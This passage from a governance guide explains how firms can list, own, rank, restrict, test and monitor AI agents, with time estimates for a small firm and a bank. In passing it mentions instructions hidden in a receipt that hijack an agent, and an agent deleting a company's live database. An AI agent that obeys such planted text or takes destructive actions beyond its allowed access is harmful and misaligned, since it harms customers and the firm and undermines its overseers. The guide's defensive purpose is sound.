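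| A receipt contains hidden orders | Security software scans files for malicious code | No, because the attack is ordinary English |
| The agent passes a test once | Testers accept the software and move on | No, because the next run may go differently |
| A customer's agent claims a refund | Staff check the customer's identity | No, because they also need to know what the agent may do for her |

The case for existing procedures is strongest on access, payments and suppliers. Companies have decades of experience with these, and PocketOS lost its database through a failure that an ordinary security review should look for. A separate AI committee could make matters worse. It might approve the refund agent in March, and then an engineer who has never heard of the committee might extend the payment key in April.

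Existing procedures fail where they assume that software does the same thing every time and that text can't do harm. Several participants at the Bank of England's meetings said that their traditional way of validating models, which relies on understanding how a model turns its inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting the system as a whole.

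People other than engineers should also approve the choice of harness. The FCA and the Bank of England published papers on AI for cyber defence in September 2026. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* concludes from them that designing a harness is a decision about risk and governance as well as technology. At the retailer, whoever is responsible for lost money should therefore help decide whether the harness or the model enforces the £50 limit.

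So the retailer can leave each task with the people who already do it, without creating a new department, and add a few rules, such as treating instructions as code and requiring repeated test runs. The main danger is then that security staff and the customer service team each assume the other is watching the agent. Naming one owner can prevent that. A bank with hundreds of agents has a better case for a central team, because somebody has to notice when two agents with different owners start to depend on each other.

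### Five steps, cheapest first

An organisation that has none of this in place can list its agents, name the people responsible for each, rank the agents by the harm they could do, reduce their permissions, and then test the most dangerous ones. No authority prescribes this order, but the early steps take little effort and save work later, since nobody has to test a permission that the agent no longer has. If somebody finds an agent that can delete live data, however, they should restrict it that day, before finishing the list.

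Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises financial firms to map the AI they use, including any that their service providers depend on. This is sensible for other organisations too, because they can't restrict an agent they don't know about. The retailer's managers won't know about every agent, so as well as asking them, it should check invoices for AI subscriptions, the applications that staff have connected to company email, and the keys that its payment and cloud providers have issued. It should also ask its suppliers, since a supplier can add an agent to a product the retailer bought years ago. It should record each agent's configuration and credentials.

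Next, drawing on the NCSC's advice, the retailer names an owner, an approver, a monitor and someone who can stop the agent. The FCA will also expect financial firms to explain who oversees an AI system day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. At the retailer, the head of customer service could own the refund agent and decide what it is for, while the finance manager would approve its access to payments. The owner and approver should be different people, because the owner benefits when the agent handles more cases and may be too ready to grant it more access. A refunds supervisor would monitor the agent and be able to stop it, with a deputy for holidays.

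The organisation can rank its agents by possible harm to focus its effort where it is most useful. Hong Kong's regulator takes this approach, asking for controls that match an application's authority and potential impact instead of human approval for every output. For each agent, the retailer can identify the worst thing the agent's credentials allow, then ask who would suffer and whether anyone could undo it.

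Suppose the retailer also has an agent that writes up meetings and a coding agent that can log in to the live order database. The retailer should start with the coding agent, because it could delete every order in seconds, even though it never deals with customers. The refund agent comes next. It can lose £1,500 in a day, which the retailer can afford, but a wrong refusal or a leaked address would hurt a customer. The meeting agent comes last, unless someone has given it access to the whole company's email.

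The fourth step, reducing permissions, has the broadest support. The Five Eyes agencies and the NCSC advise it, the loss at PocketOS shows what can happen without it, and it fits Pan and colleagues' finding that reliability comes mostly from the design of the system. The retailer can log which tools each agent uses over a month, then remove its access to the rest. Some of the removed permissions will turn out to be necessary, perhaps at Christmas, and staff can do the tasks that need them by hand until someone restores the access.

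Testing comes last because it takes the most work. However, the experiments that compared chat with tool use are a good reason not to rely on a supplier's tests of the model alone for the agents at the top of the ranking. An agent that hasn't launched should still pass its tests before it gets access to anything real.

### A firm of 20 people and a bank

The time these steps take depends on how many agents an organisation has and what they can do. The figures below are rough estimates for planning and don't come from a regulator or a survey. They assume the small firm has three agents, all bought, and the bank has 300, ten of which could do serious harm.

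| Step | Firm of 20 people | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents | One person checks invoices, connected applications and keys: 3 hours | Software searches for unknown agents, and owners complete a record for each: about 600 hours |
| Name people | A director owns all three agents, and two people can stop them: 30 minutes | Each agent has its own owner, approver and monitor, and a senior manager answers for all of them |
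| Rank by harm | The director asks the three questions about each agent: 1 hour | Owners propose a rank, and the risk department checks it |
| Reduce permissions | Switch off unused tools, and let agents draft payments but not make them: 4 hours | Short-lived credentials for each task, with limits in the payment systems' own code |
| Test | An afternoon on the most dangerous agent: 4 hours | Two testers spend three weeks on each of the ten agents: 60 weeks of work |
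| Keep watch | Compare payments with orders, and repeat the list every three months: 1 hour a week | Someone on duty at all times: at least five full-time staff |

The small firm's first five steps take 12.5 hours, or less than two working days. Its director will have to do several jobs, which removes the check that separate people would provide. The firm can restore some of that check by having a second person make every payment an agent drafts. It doesn't need its own copy of a payment system if the supplier offers a test account. If a supplier can't say how to switch its agent off, the firm should choose another product.

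Testing ten agents would take the bank more than a year of one person's time. Covering a post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, not counting holiday cover, so the bank has good reason to limit how many agents work at night. It should also have testers who don't report to an agent's owner, since an owner with a launch date to meet may be too easily satisfied.

A bank has more work to do on its suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms in the survey considered their cloud providers both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. A bank can test such a plan on one agent by switching it off for a day and having staff do its work. The bank would learn how many people it needs and whether they still know how to do the job.

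Either organisation can do less if its agents do less. Mondaq notes that a financial firm whose AI has little autonomy and a lot of human involvement may be able to treat its use as fairly low risk, and that the FCA's expectations are likely to rise as firms depend more on AI. The FCA also recommends that firms consider cyber insurance. Before relying on a policy, a firm should ask whether the policy covers money that the firm's own agent paid out with valid credentials, because an insurer might not regard that as an attack.
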